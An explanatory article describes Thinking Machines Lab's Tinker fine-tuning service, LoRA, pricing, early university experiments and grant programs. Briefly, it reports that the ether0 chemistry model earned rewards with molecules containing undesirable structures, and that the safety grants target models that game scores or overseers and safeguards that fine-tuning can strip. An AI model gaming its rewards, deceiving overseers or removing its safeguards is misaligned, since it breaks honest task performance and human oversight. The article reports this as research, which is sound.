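# University users of Tinker and the research and teaching grants of Thinking Machines Lab

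## What Tinker does and why university groups wanted it

Tinker is a paid online service for training open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The customer writes the training algorithm, and Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco AI company, supplies the computers. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the company in February 2025, and by July it had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025).

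Tinker was Thinking Machines Lab's first product. It opened on 1 October 2025 as a free private beta with a waitlist, and the company planned to start charging within weeks. In the launch announcement, the company named four groups that had already used it. Three were at universities: the Goedel team at Princeton, which trained models to prove mathematical theorems; the Rotskoff group at Stanford, which trained a model on chemistry problems; and the SkyRL group at Berkeley, which tested its own training procedure with several tool-using agents. The fourth was Redwood Research, an AI safety lab.

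### Post-training without Tinker

A language model gets its general abilities from a first round of training on a very large amount of text. Post-training is any later training that gives the model a particular skill or behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, which requires a stock of good ones. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program scores each one, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL needs only a way to score answers, such as a program that checks a proof.

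Both are hard to do on a large model with a university's equipment. The graphics processors (GPUs) must hold the model's parameters, plus a gradient and the optimizer's running averages for each parameter. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* puts the memory needed to train every parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model at more than 60 gigabytes. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need over 600 gigabytes, or about eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that Tinker offered at launch would need about 25 of them.

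Training also takes software work. Someone has to split the model and the data across the GPUs, keep the GPUs synchronized, and restart the run when a machine fails. RL adds a second system, which generates the answers and needs a new copy of the parameters every time they change. Free libraries such as DeepSpeed handle part of this work, but *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that DeepSpeed's users still have to find their own GPUs and manage complicated configuration files. A doctoral student with an idea about training could easily spend most of the project on infrastructure.

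### One training step

The Tinker API is a small set of commands that a user's program calls to run training and sampling on remote hardware. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* documentation, the user writes an ordinary Python script that runs on a machine without a GPU, such as a laptop. The script contains the data, the training loop and the choice of loss function, which calculates the number that training tries to reduce. The model is on the company's cluster, which does the heavy computation.

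Thinking Machines Lab's *Training and Sampling* is a beginner's guide that teaches a model Pig Latin by SFT. Its script begins with seven pairs such as "banana split" and "anana-bay plit-say", and cuts them into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Each token of the question gets a weight of 0 and each token of the answer a weight of 1, so that only the answer counts. From there the script uses four kinds of command:

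- `forward_backward` sends the examples to the cluster. The cluster works out the probability p that the model gives to each correct token and adds up the loss, −Σ w log p, where w is the token's weight. It then computes the gradient, which tells for each trainable parameter how the loss would respond to a small change. Nothing in the model has changed yet.
- `optim_step` uses the gradient to update the trainable parameters.
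- `sample` generates text from the trained model.
- `save_state` stores the parameters together with the optimizer's running averages, so that training can resume later. Sister commands save a copy for sampling or for download.

After six updates, the model in the guide's example translates "coffee break" into Pig Latin as "offe-bay eak-bay" and similar near misses; the first word should be "offee-cay". The company presents the exercise as a demonstration of the commands and warns that six passes over one small batch is not a good way to train.

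RL uses the same commands in a different order, with `sample` first. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once. The user's script scores the attempts 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common method then subtracts the average, 0.25, which gives "advantages" of 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The script sends the attempts back through `forward_backward` with an RL objective. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation* describes one that multiplies each token's advantage by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the model in training and q is its probability under the copy that generated the text. The ratio corrects for differences between the two. After `optim_step`, the correct attempt is more likely and the wrong ones are less likely. The script then refreshes the sampling copy and starts on the next batch. If all four attempts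 had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

If a GPU fails during this, the cluster restores the training state on healthy machines and repeats the work, and the user's script only has to wait longer for its result.

With most commercial post-training services, the customer uploads a dataset and the provider runs an algorithm that the customer can't change. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, preferred Tinker's approach to this "upload your data, we'll post-train your LLM" model. VentureBeat reported his estimate that Tinker users keep about 90% of the control over the algorithm and avoid about 90% of the infrastructure trouble. Those figures are a rough impression, but control over the algorithm matters a lot to university groups, because the algorithm is often what they want to study. The Berkeley group's experiment,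 for example, used an asynchronous training loop, in which the model kept generating answers while training continued, and upload services don't offer that option.

Users can also write loss functions that the company didn't anticipate. The cluster sends back the logarithms of the token probabilities, and users compute the loss from them on their own machine, which requires an extra pass through the model. A custom loss works on token probabilities, so it can't be used for methods whose loss depends on the model's internal activations. But the commands specify only what to compute, so other people can write their own backend (the software and hardware that carry the commands out), as Moritz and Griggs later did with the SkyRL team.

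### LoRA, and how users share a model

Tinker doesn't train all of a model's parameters. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small added set, the adapter. A language model consists largely of big matrices of numbers. LoRA replaces each such matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the rank (the width of B and the height of A) and α is a constant that sets the size of the adapter's effect. B starts at zero, so at the outset W' equals W and the model behaves exactly as before.

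A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million entries. At rank 32, B is 5,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 5,000. Each has 160,000 entries, so training adjusts 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million, or 1.3% as many. Gradients and running averages shrink in the same proportion. Computation falls by less, since the data still has to pass through W in both directions. For a square matrix of side N, full-parameter training takes 3N² multiplications per token, and LoRA at rank r takes 2N² + 6Nr. In this example, LoRA takes 51 million multiplications per token, roughly two thirds of the 75 million for full-parameter training.

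The company's larger saving comes from sharing one copy of a model among users. Ten users who each trained all the parameters of the same model would need ten complete copies of it. With LoRA the original matrices never change, so one copy serves all ten, and each user adds only an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* describes pools of machines that work in fixed rounds, or "clock cycles", each of which can process several users' adapters together. A group with small batches of data then doesn't leave expensive GPUs idle, and it pays only for the computation it uses, but its training is slower. A small batch takes as long as a large one, and a script that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it sends `optim_step` needs three cycles for a step that could take one.

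All this is useful only if an adapter can learn as well as a whole model. Thinking Machines Lab's main evidence is its own September 2025 study, *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues. They compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full-parameter training on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate (the size of each update) in every condition. The search mattered because LoRA's best rate was about ten times higher, so a comparison at equal rates would have put one method at a disadvantage. LoRA did as well as full-parameter training on small and medium-sized SFT datasets, and in RL it did so even at rank 1.

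The RL result makes sense because the score at the end of an attempt gives the model very little information, perhaps one bit for right or wrong. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits in all. Even a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, which is ample room to store that information.

Schulman and colleagues also reported where LoRA falls short:

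- When a dataset holds more information than the adapter has room for, LoRA learns less efficiently.
- In some settings it copes worse with large batches, and a higher rank doesn't help.
- It has to cover all the layers, above all the feed-forward layers that hold most of the parameters. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse even with the same number of trained parameters.

The RL comparisons were also narrow. They used mathematics problems with a right answer and models of 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest on Tinker. The company was also about to sell a service that depended on the conclusion. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* provides some outside support. It found the same match on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, though again with little data. The claim is therefore fairly safe for a group that wants to teach a model one narrow skill, but much less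 so for one that wants to train it on a large body of new text. In November 2025 the company's documentation listed full-parameter training as a planned feature, but a year later Tinker still offers only LoRA.

### Models and prices at the end of 2026

The waitlist ended on 12 December 2025, when Tinker became generally available, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). In its *Tinker* announcement that day, Thinking Machines Lab also added image input and Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

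Users pay by the token, with separate rates for reading a prompt, generating text and training. The table lists selected rates from Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* as of mid-November 2026, in dollars per million tokens. Most of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the price depends mainly on how many they use.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Prompt | Generation | Training |
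|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B / 8B | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117B / 5B | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.737 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B / 17B | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Inkling | 975B / 41B | 1.87 | 4.68 | 5.61 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 |

An RL run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each would generate 320 million tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per attempt. At these rates, generating and training on them would cost about $330 on Qwen3-8B, $3,300 on Inkling and $18,000 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro, not counting the charge for prompts. A research project usually needs many such runs, if only to find a good learning rate.

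Thinking Machines Lab released the first model in its own Inkling family in July 2026, with open weights. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *Inkling* (2026) that the company did not call it the strongest model available and offered it mainly as a base for customers to train further on Tinker. A second generation followed in November, starting with Inkling 2 Small. The company released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), the model has 26.4 billion parameters, needs about 20 gigabytes of memory and runs on a laptop. LLM Reference, an independent catalogue, lists the price of its generated text as $0.50 per million tokens.

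Thinking Machines Lab removes older models from Tinker as it adds new ones. On 12 June 2026 it retired the whole Llama series and many of the Qwen models, including the 235-billion-parameter one from the launch. The Stanford chemistry group had used a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Anyone who wants to repeat that experiment with the same base model can still get the weights but will have to train it elsewhere.

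## The first experiments at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley

When Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker, it described each of the three university projects in one line and gave no scores. The early figures come from a Princeton researcher's post and press coverage, and the two sources' figures for Princeton differ.

### Princeton: theorem proving in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user writes a theorem as a formal statement and then a proof as a series of steps, and Lean's compiler either accepts the proof or returns error messages about the steps that fail. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, give this toy statement:

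`theorem fourIsPrime (a : ℕ) (ha : a = 4) : a.Prime := by sorry`

The statement is that if a natural number a equals 4, then a is prime. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the missing proof. The statement is false, so no proof of it will compile, but a prover can still prove its negation. The Princeton group adds such negations to its training problems.

MiniF2F is a set of Lean problems from high-school competitions, some as hard as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Its test half has 244 problems. The usual score is pass@32, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts. Lean rejects wrong attempts automatically, so they use only computing time, but the measure is generous. A model that can prove a problem one time in ten has a 97% chance of getting credit for it. Some problems are also easier in Lean than in the original. One 1981 IMO problem requires the exact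 value of f(4, 1981), while the MiniF2F version requires only a general rule that is a step toward it.

Goedel-Prover-V2, which the group released in July and August 2025, comes in two sizes, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues started from Qwen models and trained them in four stages:

1. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an existing prover, wrote proofs for a large set of statements. The group kept the correct ones and used them for SFT.
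2. The group added examples of self-correction, in which the model sees a failed proof with Lean's error messages and writes a repaired version. The largest DeepSeek prover, with 671 billion parameters, produced its share of these examples on 144 Nvidia H100 GPUs. A second round of SFT followed.
3. Another model wrote easier versions of the problems that the prover couldn't solve and harder versions of those it could. The group used these for a third round of SFT.
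4. In RL, half of the inputs asked for a complete proof and half for a correction. The updates used only problems that the model solved in some of its attempts but in no more than 75% of them.

In the later stages, the model's attempts at a problem became more alike. Its success rate on a single attempt rose, but pass@32 fell, because 32 similar attempts are not much better than one. The group countered this by taking a weighted average of the starting parameters θ₀ and the trained parameters θ, (1 − c)θ₀ + cθ, with c between 0 and 1.

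The Tinker trial covered a small part of this. On launch day Chi Jin, senior author on the Goedel-Prover-V2 paper, reported that the group had used LoRA with 20% of the SFT data and reached about 81% pass@32. Full-parameter SFT on the same data did equally well. VentureBeat instead credited the Tinker model with 88.1%, or 90.4% with self-correction. Both the 2025 paper and the version Lin, Tang and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR give those scores for the finished 32-billion-parameter prover.

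| Model | Training | MiniF2F pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Tinker trial | SFT with LoRA, 20% of the data | about 81% |
| Comparison model | Full-parameter SFT, same data | about 81% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | All four stages, with averaging | 84.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | All four stages, with averaging | 88.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B with self-correction | The same model, with two rounds of repair | 90.4% |

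The finished prover predates Tinker's launch, and Lin and colleagues name LLaMA-Factory, a free training library, as their software for SFT. VentureBeat's account wrongly makes the trial look like a record-setting run on Tinker. The gap between 81% and 88.1% is about 17 problems, and it doesn't show that LoRA is weaker, because the finished model also had more data, RL and averaging.

In the trial, LoRA matched full-parameter SFT to within a few problems on a modest set of proofs. This was an easier test than the full dataset would have been, because the trial left out four fifths of the data, and Schulman and colleagues had found that LoRA falls behind when a dataset holds more information than the adapter can store. The result therefore doesn't show whether a group could train a complete Goedel-Prover on Tinker, and it doesn't cover RL or self-correction. Averaging, at least, would be easy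 with LoRA, because the trained model is the starting model plus an adapter. Multiplying the adapter by c has the same effect as averaging the two models with weight c on the trained one.

### Princeton's later provers

The group's next two systems didn't rely on Tinker, as far as their papers show. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) turned from competition mathematics to computer programs. In a typical task, a program finds the one number in a list that occurs once when all the others occur twice. The prover must show that the program gives the right answer for every such list, which is a much stronger guarantee than testing it on a few.

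These proofs are long, so the model first splits the goal into smaller statements, or lemmas, and then proves each one. A split gets a score of zero if the lemmas don't imply the goal or if random testing finds a counterexample to one of them. Otherwise the score depends on how much simpler the lemmas are. Li and colleagues measure the difficulty d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators, and compute

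r = 1 − T log(Σ exp(dᵢ/T)) / d(goal)

where the sum runs over the lemmas and T is a smoothing constant; negative values count as zero. The logarithm comes out close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma when T is small. In the list example the goal has 18 operators and two lemmas have 7 and 8, so with T = 1 the score is 0.54. The same score serves as the reward in RL and as the way to choose between splits when the finished prover is at work.

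Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 432,000 examples from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, and then with reinforcement learning (RL). The resulting prover solved 62.0% of 427 tasks, compared with 23.8% for the best of the other systems. The systems didn't all get the same amount of computation, and the new prover could search for up to 30 minutes per problem. Most of the gain came from the search and SFT. On one of the three benchmarks, RL raised the score only from 66.1% to 68.8%.

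The paper doesn't mention Tinker. Li and colleagues used two free libraries, LLaMA-Factory for SFT and verl for RL on 16 GPUs. They could afford only one RL run, so they can't say whether the small gain from RL was more than chance. A few repeat runs on Tinker would probably have been affordable. The run had 100 steps with 64 prompts each and eight attempts per prompt, or 51,200 attempts. If each attempt took 4,000 tokens, generating and training on them would cost about $210 at Tinker's November 2026 prices for Qwen3-8B. This estimate leaves out the prompts, the Lean checks and the calls to outside models, and it assumes that LoRA would work as well.

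*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) presents an agent framework, a program that calls a language model many times and gives it tools. The team used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, through a paid API and did not train it. The model first writes a "blueprint", a graph of definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem. Separate calls then try to prove all the lemmas in parallel, with access to the Lean compiler and a search tool for existing theorems. When a call fails to prove a lemma, the model revises the blueprint and keeps the parts it has already proved.

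A failed lemma is often useful. The blueprint for a 1971 problem from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, included the claim that every non-decreasing, completely multiplicative function with integer values is a power function. The prover found a counterexample, the function that is zero everywhere. The next blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1, which rules that function out.

Goedel-Architect solved 242 of the 244 MiniF2F problems, or 99.2%, with one blueprint per problem and up to eight revisions. The paper labels this pass@1, but one pass includes many model calls, so the figure isn't comparable with a single attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems, Goedel-Architect solved 75.6% for $294 in API fees. A separate run with up to four attempts per problem, guided by proofs in ordinary language, reached 88.8% and cost $985.67. Goedel-Prover-V2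 had solved about 13% of PutnamBench.

Part of this progress came from a stronger base model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the same tools but no blueprint solved 97.1% of MiniF2F in 32 attempts, so the blueprint could add little there. On a sample of 200 PutnamBench problems, it solved 54.5%, while Goedel-Architect solved 76% of them. Within a year, the group's best results on competition mathematics no longer depended on post-training its own model. Training a small model still helped with proofs about programs, where models have far fewer examples to learn from.

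### Stanford: from chemical names to formulas

Grant Rotskoff's group at Stanford used RL to teach a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to turn systematic chemical names into molecular formulas. These names follow the rules of IUPAC, the international chemistry union, and describe a molecule's structure. Take 2-methylpropan-1-ol:

- "Propan" means a chain of three carbon atoms with single bonds. With hydrogen atoms in all the free places, that is C3H8.
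- "1-ol" puts an oxygen atom between the first carbon and one of its hydrogens, which gives C3H8O.
- "2-methyl" replaces a hydrogen on the second carbon with a CH3 group. The net change is one carbon and two hydrogens, so the answer is C4H10O.

A model that adds the CH3 group without removing the hydrogen will give the wrong formula, C4H11O. Long names require dozens of such steps.

The task suits RL because every name has one correct formula. A script can compare the model's answer with a stored one and score it 1 or 0, without a chemist. The opposite task is harder to score because many molecules share a formula. Butan-1-ol, for example, is also C4H10O. FutureHouse's *ether0*, which announces another chemistry model, includes a sample question whose answer can be any compound with the formula C27H37N3O4. The scoring program has to count the atoms and check that the molecule is plausible.

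According to VentureBeat, accuracy rose from 15% to 50%. It did not describe the test set, give the number of training problems or the cost, or compare the result with SFT or full-parameter training. Chemists already have ordinary software for this conversion, so the result matters as a test of the training method rather than as a new tool for chemistry.

The initial 15% accuracy was important because, in RL that compares attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing when all of them fail or all succeed. If the model has a 15% chance on every problem and makes 16 attempts at each, about 93% of the problems will produce at least one right answer, compared with fewer than 2% if the chance is 0.1%. An average of 15% could also come from a model that always solves the same 15% of the problems and never the rest, but RL could not have improved such a model. Since accuracy did rise, the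 model must sometimes have been right on problems that it usually got wrong.

Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MiST*, studied this condition in chemistry and called it "latent solvability". When they applied RL directly to small general models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, it failed on all but the simpler problems because none of the models' attempts were correct. They then trained the models on 2.9 billion tokens of mostly chemical text, followed by SFT on another billion. RL then raised accuracy at naming organic reactions from 10.9% to 63.9%. A group that can train a 70-billion-parameter model may be able to skip the extra preparation, because a larger model is more likely to have learned some chemistry already. This was probably part of Tinker's appeal for the Stanford group, though nobody has reported the same experiment on a smaller Llama.

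Stanford's trial was far smaller than the training of ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization in San Francisco, released in June 2025. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0 on 640,730 problems of 18 kinds, including designing molecules, predicting reactions and turning IUPAC names into full structures. They first trained seven specialist models, each on 24 to 72 H100 GPUs, then combined them into one model by SFT and ran a final round of RL on 384 H100s for four days. The final round alone took almost 37,000 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

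Even at this scale, problems without a mix of right and wrong attempts at times made up as much as 90% of a batch, so Narayanan and colleagues kept a store of problems on which the model had recently had mixed results and drew part of each batch from it. They also had to stop the model from earning rewards with molecules that met the stated conditions but contained undesirable structures. Name-to-formula conversion can't be exploited in this way, so it is a good first experiment but a poor guide to how RL would work on open-ended chemistry. Rotskoff later received one of Thinking Machines Lab's research grants.

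### Berkeley: training while the agents work

Thinking Machines Lab described the SkyRL group's project as an asynchronous, off-policy RL loop with several agents that use tools over many turns. Each agent is a language model that writes a command, which a program such as a code interpreter or a search engine runs, and then reads the output before writing the next command. One agent's output can also become another's input, and the score may arrive only when all the agents have finished.

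Such attempts differ greatly in length, which is a problem for ordinary RL. In the simplest loop, the model makes a batch of attempts, and training begins only when all of them have finished. If eight attempts run at the same time, and seven take two minutes while one takes ten, the machines use 24 of their 80 minutes of capacity, or 30%.

An asynchronous loop starts a new attempt as soon as one ends and trains on whatever attempts are ready. If the model is updated every two minutes, a ten-minute attempt comes from a version about five updates old by the time the loop trains on it. Learning from text that a different version of the model wrote is called off-policy training. It saves time, but the old attempts are a biased sample of what the current model would do.

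The remedy is to weight each sample by p/q, the same ratio of current to old probability that Tinker's RL objective uses. If the old version chose answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, while the current one chooses each half the time, 100 old samples contain about 20 As and 80 Bs. The weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for A and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for B, so both weighted counts are about 50, as they would be with fresh samples. The script needs to save q when it collects each sample, because computing q later would require the old version of the model.

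The correction can't recover answers that the old version never gave. It also becomes unstable over a long text, because the ratio for the whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current model gives each of 1,000 tokens 1% more probability than the old version did, the product is about 21,000, and that attempt would far outweigh all the others in the batch. Most methods therefore apply each token's ratio separately, which is less exact but much more stable.

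They also clip the ratio. In the objective that Narayanan and colleagues used for ether0, a token with ratio ρ and advantage A contributes the smaller of ρA and ρ′A, where ρ′ is the ratio clipped to a fixed range around 1. The Princeton group's code prover used a range from 0.8 to 1.28. If a token from a successful attempt is already 1.5 times as likely as when the model wrote it, its contribution stays at 1.28A, and the update stops raising its probability. For a token from a failed attempt, the update stops lowering the probability once the ratio drops below 0.8. Clipping keeps a few old samples from changing the model too much, but it also discards some of their training signal, so a very stale sample is of little use.

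This requires control over when sampling and training happen, which Tinker provides through separate commands. Neither Thinking Machines Lab nor VentureBeat published any measurements from the Berkeley experiment, such as the time saved, the age of the samples or the agents' success rate. Their accounts are evidence that a group could write such a loop on Tinker, but not that the loop trained better agents or trained them faster than a simpler one.

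## Grants for research and teaching, 2025 to 2026

In late October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab began offering students and scholars free credits to use Tinker, which it had launched almost a month earlier. Teaching grants provided $250 per student, meant to cover the whole course, whether students used Tinker for one assignment or for their own projects. Research grants started at $5,000 and were also open to people writing open-source software that used Tinker. There was no application deadline, and the company aimed to answer within a week.

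The announcement named three early recipients: a Stanford class taught by Diyi Yang, a Carnegie Mellon class taught by Aviral Kumar and Katerina Fragkiadaki, and Grant Rotskoff's chemistry lab at Stanford. Rotskoff's group had tried Tinker before its launch, and Yang's students already had a Tinker assignment, so at least two of the three were existing users.

### Courses

Yang's class is about human-centered language models. SALT-NLP's *CS329X HW2* (2025), an assignment due on 30 October, has each student make a model write emails in the student's own style. It covers four methods:

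- Prompting: the student describes the style in the model's instructions and trains nothing.
- SFT: the model learns from synthetic emails written to match the student's style.
- RL from AI feedback: the student trains a second model to grade emails against a personal rubric, and its grades become the scores in RL.
- DITTO, short for demonstration-iterated task optimization: a few of the student's real emails count as better than anything the model writes, and the model trains on those comparisons. This part was optional for students taking the course for fewer units.

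Students ran all of this from a notebook on a laptop. The RL part alone involves training two models, so without a service like Tinker the course would have had to find GPUs for every student. Including prompting also let students see whether training was worth the effort.

The Carnegie Mellon class covers deep reinforcement learning (RL). Its students were to use Tinker in projects to train language models and vision-language models, which also take images, with current RL methods. Projects with images had to wait until December 2025, when Tinker gained image input.

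At Duke University, Bhuwan Dhingra received a teaching grant for a course on natural language processing. Students use Tinker for post-training in their final projects, according to Duke's *New Grant Funds Hands-On Experience with Large Language Models at Duke*. A University of Virginia course on AI agents also used Tinker, and students had to install it and log in before a class on fine-tuning in March 2026. The course schedule doesn't mention a grant.

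These accounts describe assignments and plans. They don't give class sizes or show what the students' models could do, so they are evidence that instructors wanted to teach with Tinker, but not that students learned more by using it.

### What the credits buy

A class of 40 would receive 40 × $250 = $10,000. How far that goes depends on the model and the method.

SFT is cheap. A student who trains three times on 2,000 sample emails of 300 tokens each would use 1.8 million tokens, which cost 79 cents on Qwen3-8B at the November 2026 rate of $0.44 per million. The full $250 would buy about 570 million training tokens, enough for more than 300 such runs.

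RL costs more because the student pays for each token twice, once to generate it and once to train on it. For Qwen3-8B, the two rates add up to $1.04 per million tokens. The table shows how many tokens a grant could cover for both generation and training, excluding the charge for prompts. The last column uses the 320-million-token RL run from the price discussion above.

| Model | Tokens for $250 | Tokens for $5,000 | RL runs for $5,000 |
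|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 240 million | 4.8 billion | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 159 million | 3.2 billion | 10 |
| Inkling | 24 million | 486 million | 1.5 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 4.4 million | 88 million | 0.3 |

One student's credits wouldn't quite cover that run, even on Qwen3-8B. Four students who pooled their credits could do it three times, enough to try three learning rates. A teaching grant therefore suits SFT on almost any model and RL on small ones. The smallest research grant pays for a proper set of RL experiments on a small model but wouldn't cover a single run of this size on the largest ones.

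*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic idea of what a research project costs. The group used Tinker to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time. They wanted a single solution better than any known one, such as a faster program for a particular calculation on a GPU, rather than a model that was good at such problems in general. In each round, the model wrote 512 candidate solutions, a program scored them, and RL updated the model. The next round started from some of the best solutions so far. After 50 rounds, the group kept the best solution.

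Ordinary RL raises the average score, which is the wrong goal here. Yuksekgonul and colleagues instead gave an attempt with score R the advantage

A = exp(βR) / mean(exp(βR)) − 1

where the mean runs over the attempts from the same starting point and β sets how strongly the training favors the top scores. (They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model.) Take four attempts with scores of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0. Subtracting the average, as in ordinary RL, gives advantages of −0.25, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.25. With β = 10 the new formula gives −0.98, −0.83, −0.55 and 2.36. The 0.8 attempt is above average, but the training now makes it less likely, and only the best attempt gains.

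The method improved the best known bound on an Erdős problem from 0.380924 to 0.380876. In a GPU programming contest, its program took 2,198 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. An upload service would not have allowed the new training objective.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated that a run of 25,600 attempts cost about $500, assuming 3,000 tokens of prompt and 16,000 of output per attempt. The same run would cost about $730 at the November 2026 rates, so Tinker's prices for this model have probably risen. Because credits are counted in dollars, a $5,000 grant that would have paid for ten runs in early 2026 would now pay for fewer than seven.

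### A paper from a research grant

In *Evolving in Thought Space*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), a group led from MIT and the Singapore-MIT Alliance for Research and Technology, looked for a way to make the same idea more efficient. They thank Thinking Machines Lab for support through a Tinker Research Grant but don't give the amount.

They split the work between two models. A small one, usually Qwen3-8B, reads a summary of an existing solution and suggests a change in ordinary language. A much larger one, GLM-5.2, turns the suggestion into a complete program. They then use the program's score to train only the small model, through a rank-32 LoRA adapter. This saves money because the small model is cheaper to train and its suggestions are short. It also focuses training on the choice of strategy, though a good suggestion can still score poorly if the large model implements it badly.

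One task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces onto a board, scored from 0 to 100 by how densely it packs them. The two models together scored 91.89. The best earlier AI result was 89.40, from four agents with web access, and the best human-written program scored 89.10.

In a separate comparison on the same task, with GPT-OSS-120B writing the programs, training only the small model cost about 58% less than training GPT-OSS-120B itself, and the scores were close, at 83.19 and 83.72. The change from GPT-OSS-120B to GLM-5.2 therefore accounts for almost nine points of the final score. But the stronger model wasn't enough by itself, since two other search methods that used GLM-5.2 without training anything reached only 83.80 and 78.36. The computing budgets differed, so this last comparison is rough.

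A full run has 30 updates with 128 suggestions each, or 3,840 suggestions in all. If each suggestion took 5,000 tokens, generating and training on them would cost about $20 on Tinker, plus the cost of the prompts. For work like this, even a $5,000 grant would cover all the training a group could want. The calls to GLM-5.2 probably cost far more than the training, though, and a grant that can be spent only on Tinker might not pay for them.

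### Later calls

On 7 November 2025 Thinking Machines Lab invited users to submit projects for its blog, offering publicity rather than credits. The company welcomed replications, original research, datasets and software, including a version of the Tinker API that people could run on their own machines. It also listed seven studies it wanted to see.

One proposed study would test how fast RL can memorize by having a model learn a random sequence of numbers. It would check an argument by Schulman and colleagues that a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information per attempt. Suppose the target is one of 256 equally likely numbers. A single SFT example reveals it completely, which provides eight bits. A first guess in RL is almost certainly wrong, and learning whether it was right provides only about 0.04 bits on average. A score that showed how close the guess was would provide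 more, and the study would test such scoring rules against the theory.

Another proposal concerned Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles and those judgments guide training. Researchers usually start from a model already trained to follow instructions, so they can't easily tell which effects come from the principles and which from that model's existing behavior. The company suggested running the method with and without such a model. A third idea was to have a language model compare pairs of answers directly during RL, instead of first training a separate model to score them.

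The company asked for clear comparisons with other methods, examples of raw output and a search for the best learning rate. It cited the theorem provers and chemistry models from Tinker's launch as examples of the research it wanted, although the chemistry result didn't include a clear comparison with other methods.

The 2026 programs had narrower subjects and larger grants. On 19 May 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered several grants of $100,000 each, plus $25,000 in Tinker credits (*Announcing Interactivity Research Grants*). The suggested topics were tests of real-time interaction, safety in systems that respond live to several kinds of input, explanations presented as graphics or web pages, and ways for people to steer AI agents during long tasks.

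Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), published on 24 August, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. Its research directions were improving defensive skills more than offensive ones, filtering hazardous material out of training data, building safeguards that survive further training, explaining why narrow training can cause broad misbehavior, detecting models that game their scores or overseers, and estimating the added harm a released model could cause.

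Tinker suits much of this work because an obvious way to test a safeguard is to try to remove it by fine-tuning the model. But Tinker trains only LoRA adapters, while an attacker who has downloaded a model can change all of its parameters, so a safeguard that survived every attack on Tinker would still need testing elsewhere.

Applicants for the safety grants had until 25 September to send a one-page summary and the CVs of the people involved. Thinking Machines Lab promised in its guide for applicants, *Safety Research Grants*, to review applications within a week of the deadline and to provide up to six months of support with regular check-ins. The company does not name any recipients on its pages about the two 2026 programs.

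| | Research and teaching, October 2025 | Interactivity, May 2026 | Safety, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits | $250 per student; research from $5,000 | $25,000 | up to $50,000 |
| Cash | none announced | $100,000 | none |
| Deadline | none | 19 June | 25 September |
| University overhead | not stated | at most 10% of the cash | none |
| Credits expire | not stated | not stated | after 12 months |
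| Approval before publication | not stated | required for most work | required for most work |

### Conditions of the safety grants

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) restricts grant credits to the proposed project, and unused credits expire after 12 months. That is a short time for a doctoral student, whose project may change direction or be delayed until a new colleague joins.

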